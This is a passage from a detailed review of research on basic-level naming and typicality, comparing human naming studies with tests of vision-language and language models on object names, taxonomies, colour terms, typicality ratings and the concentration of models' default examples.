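| All | 2.2 | 80% |

Animals came closest to the 1976 result. When people could not make out an animal, they tended to guess "goat" or "horse", though "animal" would have been safer. Even so, the entry level, or usual name, could change from one photograph of a duck to the next. For one duck, 27 people wrote "bird" and 8 wrote "duck", while for another, 33 wrote "duck" and 3 wrote "bird".

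Most of the variation had little to do with levels. Silberer and colleagues used WordNet to compare the names in the first version with each object's existing label. Among the names that differed from the label, 28% were more general and 4% more specific, but 58% had no relation to it recorded in WordNet. Some of these were the mistakes that the second version removed. Others were correct names from categories that overlap but aren't nested, such as toast and dessert.

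He, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation*, found a similar pattern in Mandarin, using 1,319 of the photographs and about 20 names for each. Names again varied least for animals and most for buildings, people and clothing. The researchers found signs that familiarity can both reduce and increase this variation. People settle on a usual name for familiar things, so 21 of 23 speakers called one dog "dog", while a polar bear got eight answers of "polar bear" and seven of "bear". But people also have more words for things they often talk about, so a woman in a photograph can be called a woman, a lady, an adult or a tourist.

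### "Animal", "dog" or "dalmatian"

The people in these studies, like the students in 1976, had no listener. Graf, Degen and colleagues added one in *Animal, dog, or dalmatian?* (2016). They paired 56 people online and showed both members of each pair the same three pictures. The speaker knew which picture was the target and described it in a chat window, and the listener had to click on it.

The other two pictures determined how specific the name had to be. A dalmatian might appear with a greyhound and a squirrel, with two other animals that were not dogs, with one such animal and an unrelated object, or with two unrelated objects. "Dog" was ambiguous only in the first case, and in the last even "animal" was enough. Speakers used the specific name most often when another dog was present. In the other three cases they clearly preferred "dog", and they seldom said "animal" even when it would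 have worked. They also used specific names less when these were long relative to the basic name, and more when the object fitted the specific name better. A panda, for instance, had an average typicality rating of 0.98 as a panda bear and 0.75 as a bear.

Graf and colleagues combined these influences in a model of the speaker. It starts with an imagined listener who hears a word w and guesses which picture o it refers to:

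L(o|w) = exp(t(o, w)) / Σ exp(t(o′, w)), summed over the three pictures.

Here t(o, w) is how typical the object is of the word, from 0 to 1, according to ratings by a separate group. The speaker then chooses a word with probability proportional to

exp(λ · ln L(o|w) − cost(w)).

The cost is higher for long and rare words, and λ is the weight the speaker gives to being understood. Suppose the typicality ratings are these:

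| Picture | "Dalmatian" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian (the target) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Greyhound | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Squirrel | 0 | 0.05 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 |

If the other pictures show the greyhound and the squirrel, the imagined listener picks the target with a probability of 0.55 after hearing "dalmatian" and 0.40 after hearing "dog". With λ at its best estimate of 10.8 and no costs, the speaker is about 29 times as likely to say "dalmatian" as "dog". If a ball replaces the greyhound, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.55, and the speaker is only 1.8 times as likely to say "dalmatian". If the extra cost of "dalmatian" divides its odds by four, the speaker still favours "dalmatian" by seven to one with the greyhound, but favours "dog" by about two to one with the ball.

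The model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.96 when averaged over each type of context and at 0.79 for individual objects. Graf and colleagues estimated λ and the two cost weights from the same choices, so these correlations measure how well the model fits those choices, not how well it predicts new ones. The model used "animal" too often, and it did badly with sweets because people said "gummy bears" and "jelly beans" in every context.

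*Superordinate referring expressions in abstraction* (Kobrock, Uhlemann and Gotzner, 2024) identifies the immediate context and a preference for basic-level terms as the two main influences on a speaker's choice. The model of Graf and colleagues does not need a separate preference for basic-level terms, because these words tend to be short and common and therefore easy to produce. But Graf and colleagues left open why "dog" is a shorter and more common word than "dalmatian". If people shortened the words they needed most, the usefulness of the category would still be the underlying cause, as Brown thought.

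The same group later extended the approach to speakers who add words their listener does not need (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019, *When redundancy is useful*). They treated these speakers too as rationally balancing the effort of producing an utterance against how informative it is.

### Scoring a machine's names

People often name the same object differently, which makes it hard to score a machine fairly. Silberer and colleagues tested Bottom-Up, an object-labelling network from 2018, on 1,145 of the ManyNames photographs. Its answer matched the single label that came with the photograph 61% of the time. When they counted any name that people had used correctly, its score rose to 88%, compared with 91% for a person. It did much worse than humans at naming clothing (76% against 92%), often because it named the wearer instead. When the object to be named was a person, it gave the most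 common name 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a human, so its names were less varied.

Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle (2024), in *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs*, compared how often people and models use each name for the same object. They asked each of three vision-language models to name the same object many times, allowing some randomness, and kept ten answers per object. In a sample of six answers, one model, LLaVA, called an aircraft "jet" four times and "plane" twice. LLaVA matched people best, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means the same names in the same proportions. The three models are early ones, and repeated answers from one model may be a poor substitute for answers from different people.

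### Two models and 28,250 photographs

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested whether vision-language models prefer basic-level names. They took 50 photographs from each of the 565 categories in ecoset, the image collection built around common concrete nouns, and treated each category's label as its basic-level name. They asked two models, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct (11 billion parameters) and Molmo 7B-D (about 7 billion), to describe the main subject of each image "in minimal words", then checked whether the answer contained the label.

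When the prompt didn't ask for brevity, the models wrote long descriptions that mentioned the same object at several levels, such as "Air Canada passenger plane" followed by "the plane", and the researchers saw no clear preference for any one level.

In a second run, the model first had to name the type of expert who would know about the subject of the picture, say that it was one, and then describe the subject as that expert. Sawyer and colleagues expected it to use basic names less often, as dog and bird experts do. The table shows how many answers contained ecoset's label.

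| | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 17,030 (60%) | 14,766 (52%) |
| Expert instruction | 15,380 (54%) | 13,901 (49%) |

Sawyer and colleagues concluded that both models prefer the basic level as people do, and that human expertise effects carry over to them. For the first conclusion, they counted a rate of basic names above 50% as a preference, reasoning that the basic name is the one people use most. But a name can be the most common without reaching 50%, and a system can pass 50% while using basic names much less often than people do. No one gave the same photographs and instructions to people, so the human rate is unknown. In ManyNames, which used different photographs and instructions, the most common name accounts for 80% of answers.

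The scoring could undercount or overcount basic names. An answer of "sofa" would not match the label "couch", although both are at the same level. Bottom-Up's rise from 61% to 88% shows how much accepting only one label can lower a score. But the more specific name "kitchen chair" would count as basic because it contains "chair". The researchers also did not sort the remaining answers into general names, specific names, synonyms and mistakes. These unsorted answers make up about 40% of Llama's total and 48% of Molmo's, so it is unclear from the counts whether either model used basic names more often than specific ones.

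Asking for minimal words may have encouraged basic names. In Graf and colleagues' game, people avoided specific names when they were long, and a request for brevity makes length matter more.

The published test statistics are also too large. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ answers, the standard formula is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the proportion in both sets together. For Llama, the expert instruction lowered the rate by 0.0584, and the square root is 0.00416, which gives a z of 14.0. The table compares the published values with those from the formula. The second row is for a further comparison, in which both models used ecoset's label more often for living things than for other objects (63% against 59% for Llama, and 54% against 51% for Molmo).

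| Comparison | Llama, published z | Llama, from the counts | Molmo, published z | Molmo, from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and expert instruction | 77 | 14.0 | 17 | 7.3 |
| Living and non-living things | 38 | 7.0 | 30 | 4.4 |

A z above about 2 is usually considered significant, so the corrected values are still significant. However, the formula assumes that every answer is independent, and answers to 50 photographs of the same category are not. A model that labels one sofa "couch" will probably label others the same way. If answers within a category correlate at 0.3, the z values for living and non-living things should be divided by √(1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 4, which leaves 1.8 and 1.1. That difference could easily be due to which categories ecoset happens to contain.

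The drop in basic names under the expert instruction is more secure, since both runs used the same photographs, but its cause is less clear. Answers were limited to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model used some of them to introduce itself as an expert, so a few answers may have stopped before reaching the name. The counts also don't show that more specific names replaced the lost basic ones. In the example Sawyer and colleagues give, the model introduces itself as a "Marinier" and then describes "a black anchor with a yellow rope", which still uses a basic name. Telling a model to play an expert doesn't give it the extra knowledge that human experts have, though it may bring out specific words the model has already learned.

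### Copied names and shared reasons

Even a clear preference for "dog" would not show why a model uses the word. Someone who writes the caption "a dog on a lawn" may choose "dog" because it tells the reader enough, takes little effort and suits the animal. A model trained on millions of such captions can learn to produce "dog" for similar pictures without taking any of this into account. The first program of Ordonez and colleagues had no information about listeners and used no pictures when selecting a word, which shows how simple the copying can be.

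The photographs in the ecoset test cannot show whether a model is repeating the usual name for an object or choosing the name most useful to a listener, because the two are usually the same word. They would differ in the game used by Graf and colleagues. When a greyhound appears beside the dalmatian, a model that only repeats the usual name should still say "dog", while one that takes account of the listener should switch to "dalmatian". However, captions of two dogs may also contain more breed names, so a model that only imitates captions might switch too.

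Invented categories, like Murphy and Smith's made-up tools, would be a stricter test. If a model saw the new names from every level equally often and still favoured the middle level, it could not be copying a human habit. Sawyer and colleagues left it to later work to test whether models gain anything from operating at the basic level. They also suggested that training on human ratings of answers might strengthen the preference for basic names, if raters like them. Here too, the model would be learning people's choices without their reasons.

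### One photograph, several levels

People who call a picture "dog" also know that it shows an animal. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested whether vision-language models have this kind of knowledge, using about a million multiple-choice questions from six taxonomies. Each question showed a photograph and asked which of four categories from the same taxonomic level it belonged to. The three wrong options were those SigLIP scored as most similar to the photograph.

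A photograph counted as consistent only if the model chose correctly at every level, down to the most specific. This standard is strict, because a model that was right 90% of the time at each of six levels, with independent errors, would be consistent for only 53% of photographs. The table shows the results for the largest open model in the test and for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Taxonomy | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, most specific level | Every level | GPT-4o, most specific level | Every level |
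|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, by species | 54% | 36% | 64% | 43% |
| Plants, by species | 55% | 33% | 63% | 36% |
| Birds, by species | 75% | 66% | 87% | 82% |
| ImageNet's animals | 81% | 64% | 86% | 68% |
| ImageNet's artefacts | 86% | 21% | 86% | 28% |

When GPT-4o chose the right specific name for an object, it was also right at every broader level 94% of the time for birds but only 32% of the time for artefacts. In one example from the study, a model recognises an anemone fish but does not classify it as a vertebrate. Patients with semantic dementia show the reverse pattern, losing "kingfisher" before "animal". *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) reports a case more like the patients'. When LLaVA was shown one object on a grey background, it usually judged correctly whether the object belonged indoors or outdoors,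 even when it misidentified the object.

A low score does not show that a model's categories differ from people's. Many of the questions were about scientific orders or families, and someone can know blue jays well without knowing that they belong to the order Passeriformes. Everyday categories also do not always nest. For example, people think of oaks as trees but call the scrub oak a shrub.

Tan and colleagues argued that the weak point of the open models is the language model, the part that writes the answer. They tried different instructions, including one that spelled out the whole taxonomy of birds, but none helped much. They then trained simple classifiers on the image information at three points inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model: after the visual encoder, after the connection to the language model, and at the language model's last layer. At all three points, the classifiers were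 more accurate and more consistent than the model's own answers, so the information was still present at the last layer.

The researchers then removed the pictures and gave the language model the correct specific name instead. It still placed only 64% of birds and 35% of artefacts correctly at every level. Open models tended to do badly with pictures on the same taxonomies where their language models did badly with words. The original language models, before training with images, were mostly no better. Yet simple classifiers could recover the plant taxonomy almost perfectly from the language model's deeper layers. The model seems to contain information about the taxonomy that it fails to use in its answers, though the classifiers had the advantage of training on the correct categories.

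Extra training on plant questions raised the language model's consistency by 21 percentage points with words and the full model's consistency by 12 points with pictures. Tan and colleagues took the larger gain with words as further support. But for birds, the gains were almost equal, at 2.3 and 2.4 points.

Two other results limit the argument. BioCLIP 2, which matches pictures with labels and has no language model to write answers, chose the right plant species 95% of the time but was right at every level for only 38% of the photographs, so inconsistency can arise without one. GPT-4o answered the questions in words almost perfectly for birds (99%), so Tan and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to it. It reached only 42% for artefacts even in words, which suggests a problem with the questions, since WordNet's upper levels for artefacts include terms like "conveyance" that people seldom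 use. The newest models in the study belong to the Qwen3 family of 2025, so the scores don't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

### Names for colours

Colour naming, the subject of Rosch's first experiments, can be tested without a taxonomy to learn. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed six open models the 330 colour chips that Berlin and Kay had used. The models agreed with human names 83% to 100% of the time on 111 chips that are good examples of their colours, and 64% to 83% of the time on the full set.

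Part of the drop arises because the second comparison, on the full set, scored the answers against two computer models of human colour naming instead of people's own answers. People also name the chips outside the group of 111 less consistently, so a vision-language model that disagrees with the standard name for a greenish blue may be answering as many people would.

To see which names the models would choose freely, the researchers showed them 957 colours and asked "What would you call this color?" 100 times for each. All the models shared 21 terms, including green, blue and pink, which made up 68% of the answers. The models differed in their other terms. For example, GLM4.1V called a wide range of shades "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". Outside the shared terms, models mostly added words such as "light" and "dark" and seldom used separate names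 like "crimson" or "turquoise".

Gomez-Villa and colleagues also looked for each model's focal colours, those it names consistently. GLM4.1V had 24 colour names that it gave to at least one sample in all 100 attempts, while Qwen2.5 had only two. If vision alone fixed the good examples of colours, as Rosch first thought, systems that receive the same colour values might be expected to agree more closely about them. The researchers found that the choice of language model affected colour names independently of how the system processed images. This fits the evidence from Berinmo speakers that vocabulary shapes colour categories, but the models learned their colour words from people, so they cannot show where the human categories came from.

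## Typicality inside language models

Language models learn from text in which people call both robins and penguins birds. Researchers have used three methods to test whether the models also treat the robin as the better example of a bird.

One way to measure typicality in a language model is to compare embeddings. A robin counts as a more typical bird than a penguin if its embedding has a higher cosine similarity with the embedding of "bird", or with the average embedding of all the birds in the test. A second method uses word probabilities, and counts the robin as more typical if the model gives "bird" a higher probability after "A robin is a" than after "A penguin is a". A third is to ask the model for typicality ratings, as Rosch asked her students.

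These methods can disagree about the same model. Suppose the cosine with "bird" is 0.45 for "robin" and 0.52 for "penguin". The probability of "bird" is 0.20 after a prompt about a robin and 0.15 after one about a penguin, and the model rates the robin 6.8 out of 7 and the penguin 4.1. The penguin is then the more typical bird by the first measure, and the robin by the other two. Each measure is also affected by things other than typicality. A fixed embedding covers every use of a word, so "robin" may carry traces of people called Robin. The probability of "bird" depends on what else could follow, and writers have little reason to say that a robin is a bird. A rating depends on how the question is worded, and the model's training text may include published human ratings.

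### Finishing the sentence

In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) applied the second method to early language models. These included decoders such as GPT-2, which read from left to right and predict what comes next, and encoders such as BERT, which fill a gap using the words on both sides of it. The researchers made 565 sentences like "A robin is a bird" from Rosch's 1975 norms and measured the log probability of the category word.

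The rank correlations with Rosch's ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41, and larger models tended to do better. But a much simpler program that only counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia nearly matched several of the smaller networks, so some of the agreement requires only a record of common phrases.

A second experiment tested inference. People who learn something new about robins extend it to all birds more readily than if they had learned it about penguins. Misra and colleagues gave the models premises with made-up words, such as "Robins can dax", and measured the probability of "All birds can dax". A model may assign a high probability to "can dax" just because the phrase appeared recently, so the researchers also tested conclusions about the wrong category, such as fruit, and conclusions that followed a scrambled premise. These two influences accounted for 43% of the variation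 in the scores. After statistically removing them, the researchers found that the scores still correlated with typicality at 0.27 to 0.45, and that model size made little difference.

Misra and colleagues concluded that text alone was not enough for a model to acquire human-like typicality. The result could also reflect their measure, which assumes that a more plausible sentence is a more probable one. That assumption may fail because people often leave the obvious unsaid. The researchers themselves cite evidence that the adjectives parents use with children tend to describe unusual features.

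*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) reports that category words were more probable after typical members than after less typical ones in nearly all categories, though the size of the effect varied greatly. Encoders became less certain as items became less typical, while decoders became more certain, so a model's confidence is a poor substitute for a typicality rating.

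### Adding pictures to words

In *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024) averaged the embeddings of the members of each of 27 categories to get a prototype, then measured each member's cosine similarity to it. For the image models, they represented each member by the average embedding of at least 20 pictures. When they used a single picture of each bird instead, the correlation with human data ranged from −0.25 to 0.47, depending on which pictures they chose.

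| Source of the embeddings | Average correlation with human data |
|---|---|
| MiniLM, the best text model | 0.43 |
| GloVe, an older method based on which words occur together | 0.42 |
| XLNet, the weakest text model | 0.09 |
| ViT-Huge, the best image classifier | 0.15 |
| AlexNet, the oldest image classifier | 0.14 |
| CLIP, words only | 0.41 |
| CLIP, pictures only | 0.27 |
| CLIP, words and pictures | 0.41 |
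| MiniLM and AlexNet, combined by a fitted formula | 0.50 |

In the human data, an item's typicality was the share of people who named it when given 30 seconds to list members of the category, not a rating. If naming and rated typicality are as loosely related here as in Banks and Connell's norms, even embeddings that captured rated typicality perfectly would have scored about 0.55, so 0.43 would be better than it first appears.

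The gain from adding pictures is less certain. Vemuri and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each category, weighting the text and image scores to match the human data as closely as possible. As they point out, adding a second score can never make such a fit worse. In a category of 30 members, using random numbers as the second score would raise a correlation of 0.43 to about 0.46 on average. Some of the remaining gain may be real, but the CLIP results don't support it. CLIP's score, which needed no fitting, was 0.412 with words alone and 0.413 with words and pictures.

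The image classifiers' low scores do not contradict Lake's 2015 results, which concerned how typical individual photographs were. Vemuri and colleagues asked whether robins look like an average bird, and people may list robins first for reasons unrelated to their appearance.

### Clusters in more than 40 models

The largest comparison of this type is *From Tokens to Thoughts*, in which Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models. They combined Rosch's norms from 1973 and 1975 with McCloskey and Glucksberg's from 1978, which gave them 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models ranged from GloVe and word2vec, which give each word a single fixed embedding, to Llama and Qwen decoders with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

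They first tested whether the embeddings form human-like groups. A standard procedure called k-means divided each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. It assigns every item to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The researchers then compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information:

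AMI = (I − I_chance) / (I_max − I_chance).

Here, I is the amount of information one grouping gives about the other, I_chance is the amount expected by chance, and I_max is the maximum possible amount. The result is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The average was about 0.55 at the best layer of each network, which is moderate agreement. BERT reached 0.60 with 340 million parameters, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for the input layer. That figure is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where every input-layer value listed for an individual model and dataset is below 0.3 and most are below 0.1.

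They then measured typicality as the cosine similarity between an item and its category name. The table gives the rank correlations with human ratings for six of the models, based on their input embeddings.

| Model | Rosch 1973, 48 items | Rosch 1975, 552 items | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 449 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
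| BERT | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Phi 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Most models' correlations were below 0.2. The main text cites BERT's 0.38 as a high point, but this comes from the smallest dataset, which has 48 items, so the true value could lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.6. In the layers that formed the best clusters, the correlations were usually weaker, and BERT's fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure.

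### What the correlations measure

The direction of these correlations is uncertain. According to captions in the appendix, higher human scores mean less typical items, as on Rosch's scale. If so, the positive correlations would mean that the models tended to treat the items people found less typical as more typical. Shani and colleagues probably reversed the human scores and did not update the captions, since they treat positive values as agreement in the main text, and word2vec and GloVe also agreed with people in Vemuri's study, at 0.22 and 0.42. They have published the ratings, so others can check.

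The correlations also seem to cover all the categories in a dataset at once, since a value as low as 0.086 counts as significant for the 552 items. Pooling categories can hide agreement within them. Suppose three birds have cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with "bird", and three items of furniture have cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with "furniture". If people rate the items in each category 3, 2 and 1, in that order, the correlation is 1 within each category but only 0.48 across all six items, because the lowest-rated bird has a higher cosine than the highest-rated piece of furniture. Vemuri and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating a correlation for each category and then averaging.

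Input embeddings are also an odd choice for measuring a large model's judgement, because they come from a lookup table used before the network does any processing. Llama's table often contains only pieces of a word. The items in this test had 2.2 pieces on average, so the researchers averaged the embeddings of each item's pieces. They found no relation between the number of pieces and their results. Even so, Llama's input embeddings still have to pass through dozens of layers, whereas word2vec's embeddings are the final result of its training.

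In its later layers, a decoder uses its representation of "robin" in "This is a robin" to predict what comes next, so that representation need not lie near the one for "bird" even if the model can correctly identify which birds are typical. All three of Shani and colleagues' measures used embeddings, but to show that a model lacks knowledge of typicality, they would also have needed its answers. They also couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the measures required access to embeddings.

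### The compression measure

Shani and colleagues' boldest claim concerns efficiency. A good set of categories should be simple, but things in the same category should also be similar. They combined these two requirements in one score, for which lower is better:

L = complexity + β · distortion.

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. For N items in groups of sizes n₁ to n_K, it equals

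log₂ N − (1/N) · Σ n_k log₂ n_k.

Eight items have a complexity of 0 bits in a single group, 1 bit in two groups of four, and 3 bits in eight groups of one. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. Shani and colleagues set β to 1.

K-means clusters of the models' embeddings scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. The researchers concluded that language models "aggressively compress" meaning, while people keep less efficient categories that better support flexible reasoning.

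However, the comparison favours the clusters, because k-means works by reducing the squared distance between items and their cluster centres, which is exactly what distortion measures. People did not form their categories to fit a language model's embeddings. Suppose, for example, that each animal's embedding is a single number: 1 for a robin, 5 for a penguin, 6 for a salmon and 9 for a trout.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
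|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin; salmon and trout | 1.00 | 3.13 | 4.13 |
| Robin; penguin, salmon and trout | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |

K-means prefers the second grouping, which counts the penguin as a fish, and L rewards it for doing so.

Rosch's 1975 categories are also at a disadvantage because they are nearly equal in size. For ten groups, complexity is highest when all are the same size, at log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and Rosch's ten come within 0.01 bits of that maximum. If k-means finds the best ten clusters, they cannot have more distortion than the human categories, and they can have at most 0.01 bits more complexity. The human categories would therefore score worse than the k-means clusters on almost any embeddings, even random numbers.

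The result is weak evidence of how people or models trade simplicity against meaning. A fairer test would calculate distortion from people's similarity judgements, or score both groupings on a task that neither was fitted to, such as guessing an item's features, which is the task category utility is based on. Comparisons between models also require embeddings on a common scale, because doubling every number in the embeddings quadruples the distortion and leaves the complexity unchanged. Among 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no significant relation between L and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

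### How the clusters develop

Shani and colleagues examined 57 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OLMo-7B, an open model, to see when the clusters appear. The checkpoints ranged from step 1,000 to step 557,000, by which point the model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens. Agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then improved slowly. Between steps 100,000 and 500,000, the layer with the most human-like clusters moved from the 29th to the 23rd.

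Shani and colleagues interpreted the second phase as a reorganisation towards more efficient representations. Other measures, including how many of a layer's units were active, also changed quickly at first and slowly later. But the position of the best layer does not itself show efficiency, and L is a poor measure of efficiency for the reasons above. The early rise is a clearer finding, and it fits Rogers and McClelland's account, in which broad distinctions come first, although the test included no finer categories for comparison. These measures track whole groups, so they do not show when a model starts to treat a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

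### Asking for a rating

In *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, Heyman and Heyman (2023) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) the instructions and lists from two human rating studies. One study collected Dutch ratings for 15 categories from 28 people per category. The other collected English ratings for 11 categories from 54 younger and 54 older adults.

ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.58 for the Dutch norms, 0.64 for the younger English speakers and 0.60 for the older ones. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the best embedding measure averaged 0.37 on the same Dutch norms. A later method, which used context-sensitive embeddings to separate the different senses of a word, reached 0.55 for the younger English speakers. The researchers in the earlier studies could choose their best predictor after seeing the results, whereas ChatGPT had one attempt. These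 comparisons involve different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the method, but they do show that a weak result from embeddings can't be used to predict a model's answers.

Agreement varied widely among the Dutch norms, from only 0.19 for birds, below all 28 people, to 0.92 for musical instruments, above all of them. Across categories, ChatGPT was slightly below the average participant. Its average of 0.58 is not far below the 0.67 expected of a single rater in Yeh and Barsalou's data. When Heyman and Heyman repeated the questions a few days later, ChatGPT's two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.85, which is similar to the correlation for people tested a day apart.

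The language of the question also affects how closely a model's typicality ratings match people's. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (2025), Gupta, Haarer and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to answer as a 35-year-old from a given country and rate members of eight categories from 1 to 10. They averaged ten ratings for each item. The correlations with local norms were 0.74 in French, 0.69 in English, 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese.

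The human norms, which record how often people named each item, account for some of these differences. The German norms came from only 20 people. The Portuguese norms came from children, so the researchers compared a model playing an adult with schoolchildren and toddlers. The amount of training text does not explain the pattern well, because French did best with an estimated 2.9% of the text, compared with 28% for English.

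GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are several generations old, and the closest evidence on the leading models of 2026 concerns ratings other than typicality. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares model and human ratings of 751 nouns on 14 dimensions of meaning. The strongest model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89. The same models agreed with people much less when they had to come up with a word's properties themselves, so here too the result depended on the method.

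*Hey, guess what* (2026) uses a harder test, which is how typical one event is as a sequel to another. Of 28 combinations of model and instructions, only GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on scored above 0.4 for both typical and atypical sequels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing what usually happens next may require more than knowing which birds are typical, so we can't predict from this result how GPT-5.4 would rate a robin's typicality as a bird.

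### The first example that comes out

People tend to name typical members of a category early, and researchers can test a model's examples in the same way, including below the basic level. For *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds for 187 basic-level words, such as dog and pasta. They kept the answers that at least a tenth of the participants gave for a word. This left 31 kinds each for dog and pasta, but only one for sunflower.

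Eight open models then did the same task, and their examples agreed little with people's. Many of the models' examples never appeared in a large collection of Italian web pages. The share that did appear was 82% for the largest Llama model and 53% for the smallest Mistral model. It averaged 85% for foods and 52% for plants, the group for which people also listed the fewest kinds. The models often extended a real pattern, for example from a five-armed candelabrum to a thirteen-armed one. But a phrase missing from the collection isn't always an invention. Pedrotti and colleagues count the Italian for "California red fir" as an invention, although English speakers use that name for a real tree, *Abies magnifica*.

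When models do give real examples, they tend to give the same ones. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) compared the first words that 100 people associated with each of 490 cues with 100 answers from each of three models. For "beach", there were 30 different answers from people, 17 from Mistral and four from Llama. Qwen always answered "sand", as did 47% of people. Across all cues, the average number of different answers was 38.4 for people, 14.5 for Mistral, 6.8 for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen.

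These figures are for a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words, and raising it made the answers more varied but also less typical of people's. Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, found something similar with lists of animals. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named animals closer to the centre of the list than those named by 82 people, even though the models were told to play people from 30 occupations. No temperature reproduced all the features of the human lists.

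The pattern extends to much newer models. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word examples from 95 categories, generally eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. "Oak" was just as dominant when the models could answer at any length, so the one-word limit did not cause the concentration.

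Word frequency explains little of this. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the most popular answer would have made up 12% of the total on average, but it made up 63%. Parikh also examined open models at several stages of training and found the largest shift towards the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on examples of good responses.

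A model can answer "oak" almost every time even if it rates maples as typical as people do. Suppose 40% of people name an oak, 30% a maple, 20% a pine and 10% a birch. If a model raises each share to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 1, it will say "oak" 95% of the time and "maple" 5%, though the order of the four trees is unchanged. Default examples therefore show only the top of a typicality order. Exaggeration doesn't fully explain the models' answers, however, because they also largely dropped "orange" and "tomato", the second most common answers among people.

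This tendency is useful to someone who wants an example that most readers will recognise. It is less useful to someone writing a set of exercises or stories, who may get the same oak and hammer from another company's model. Qwen answered "sand" a hundred times, which also shows why asking one model repeatedly is no substitute for asking different people.
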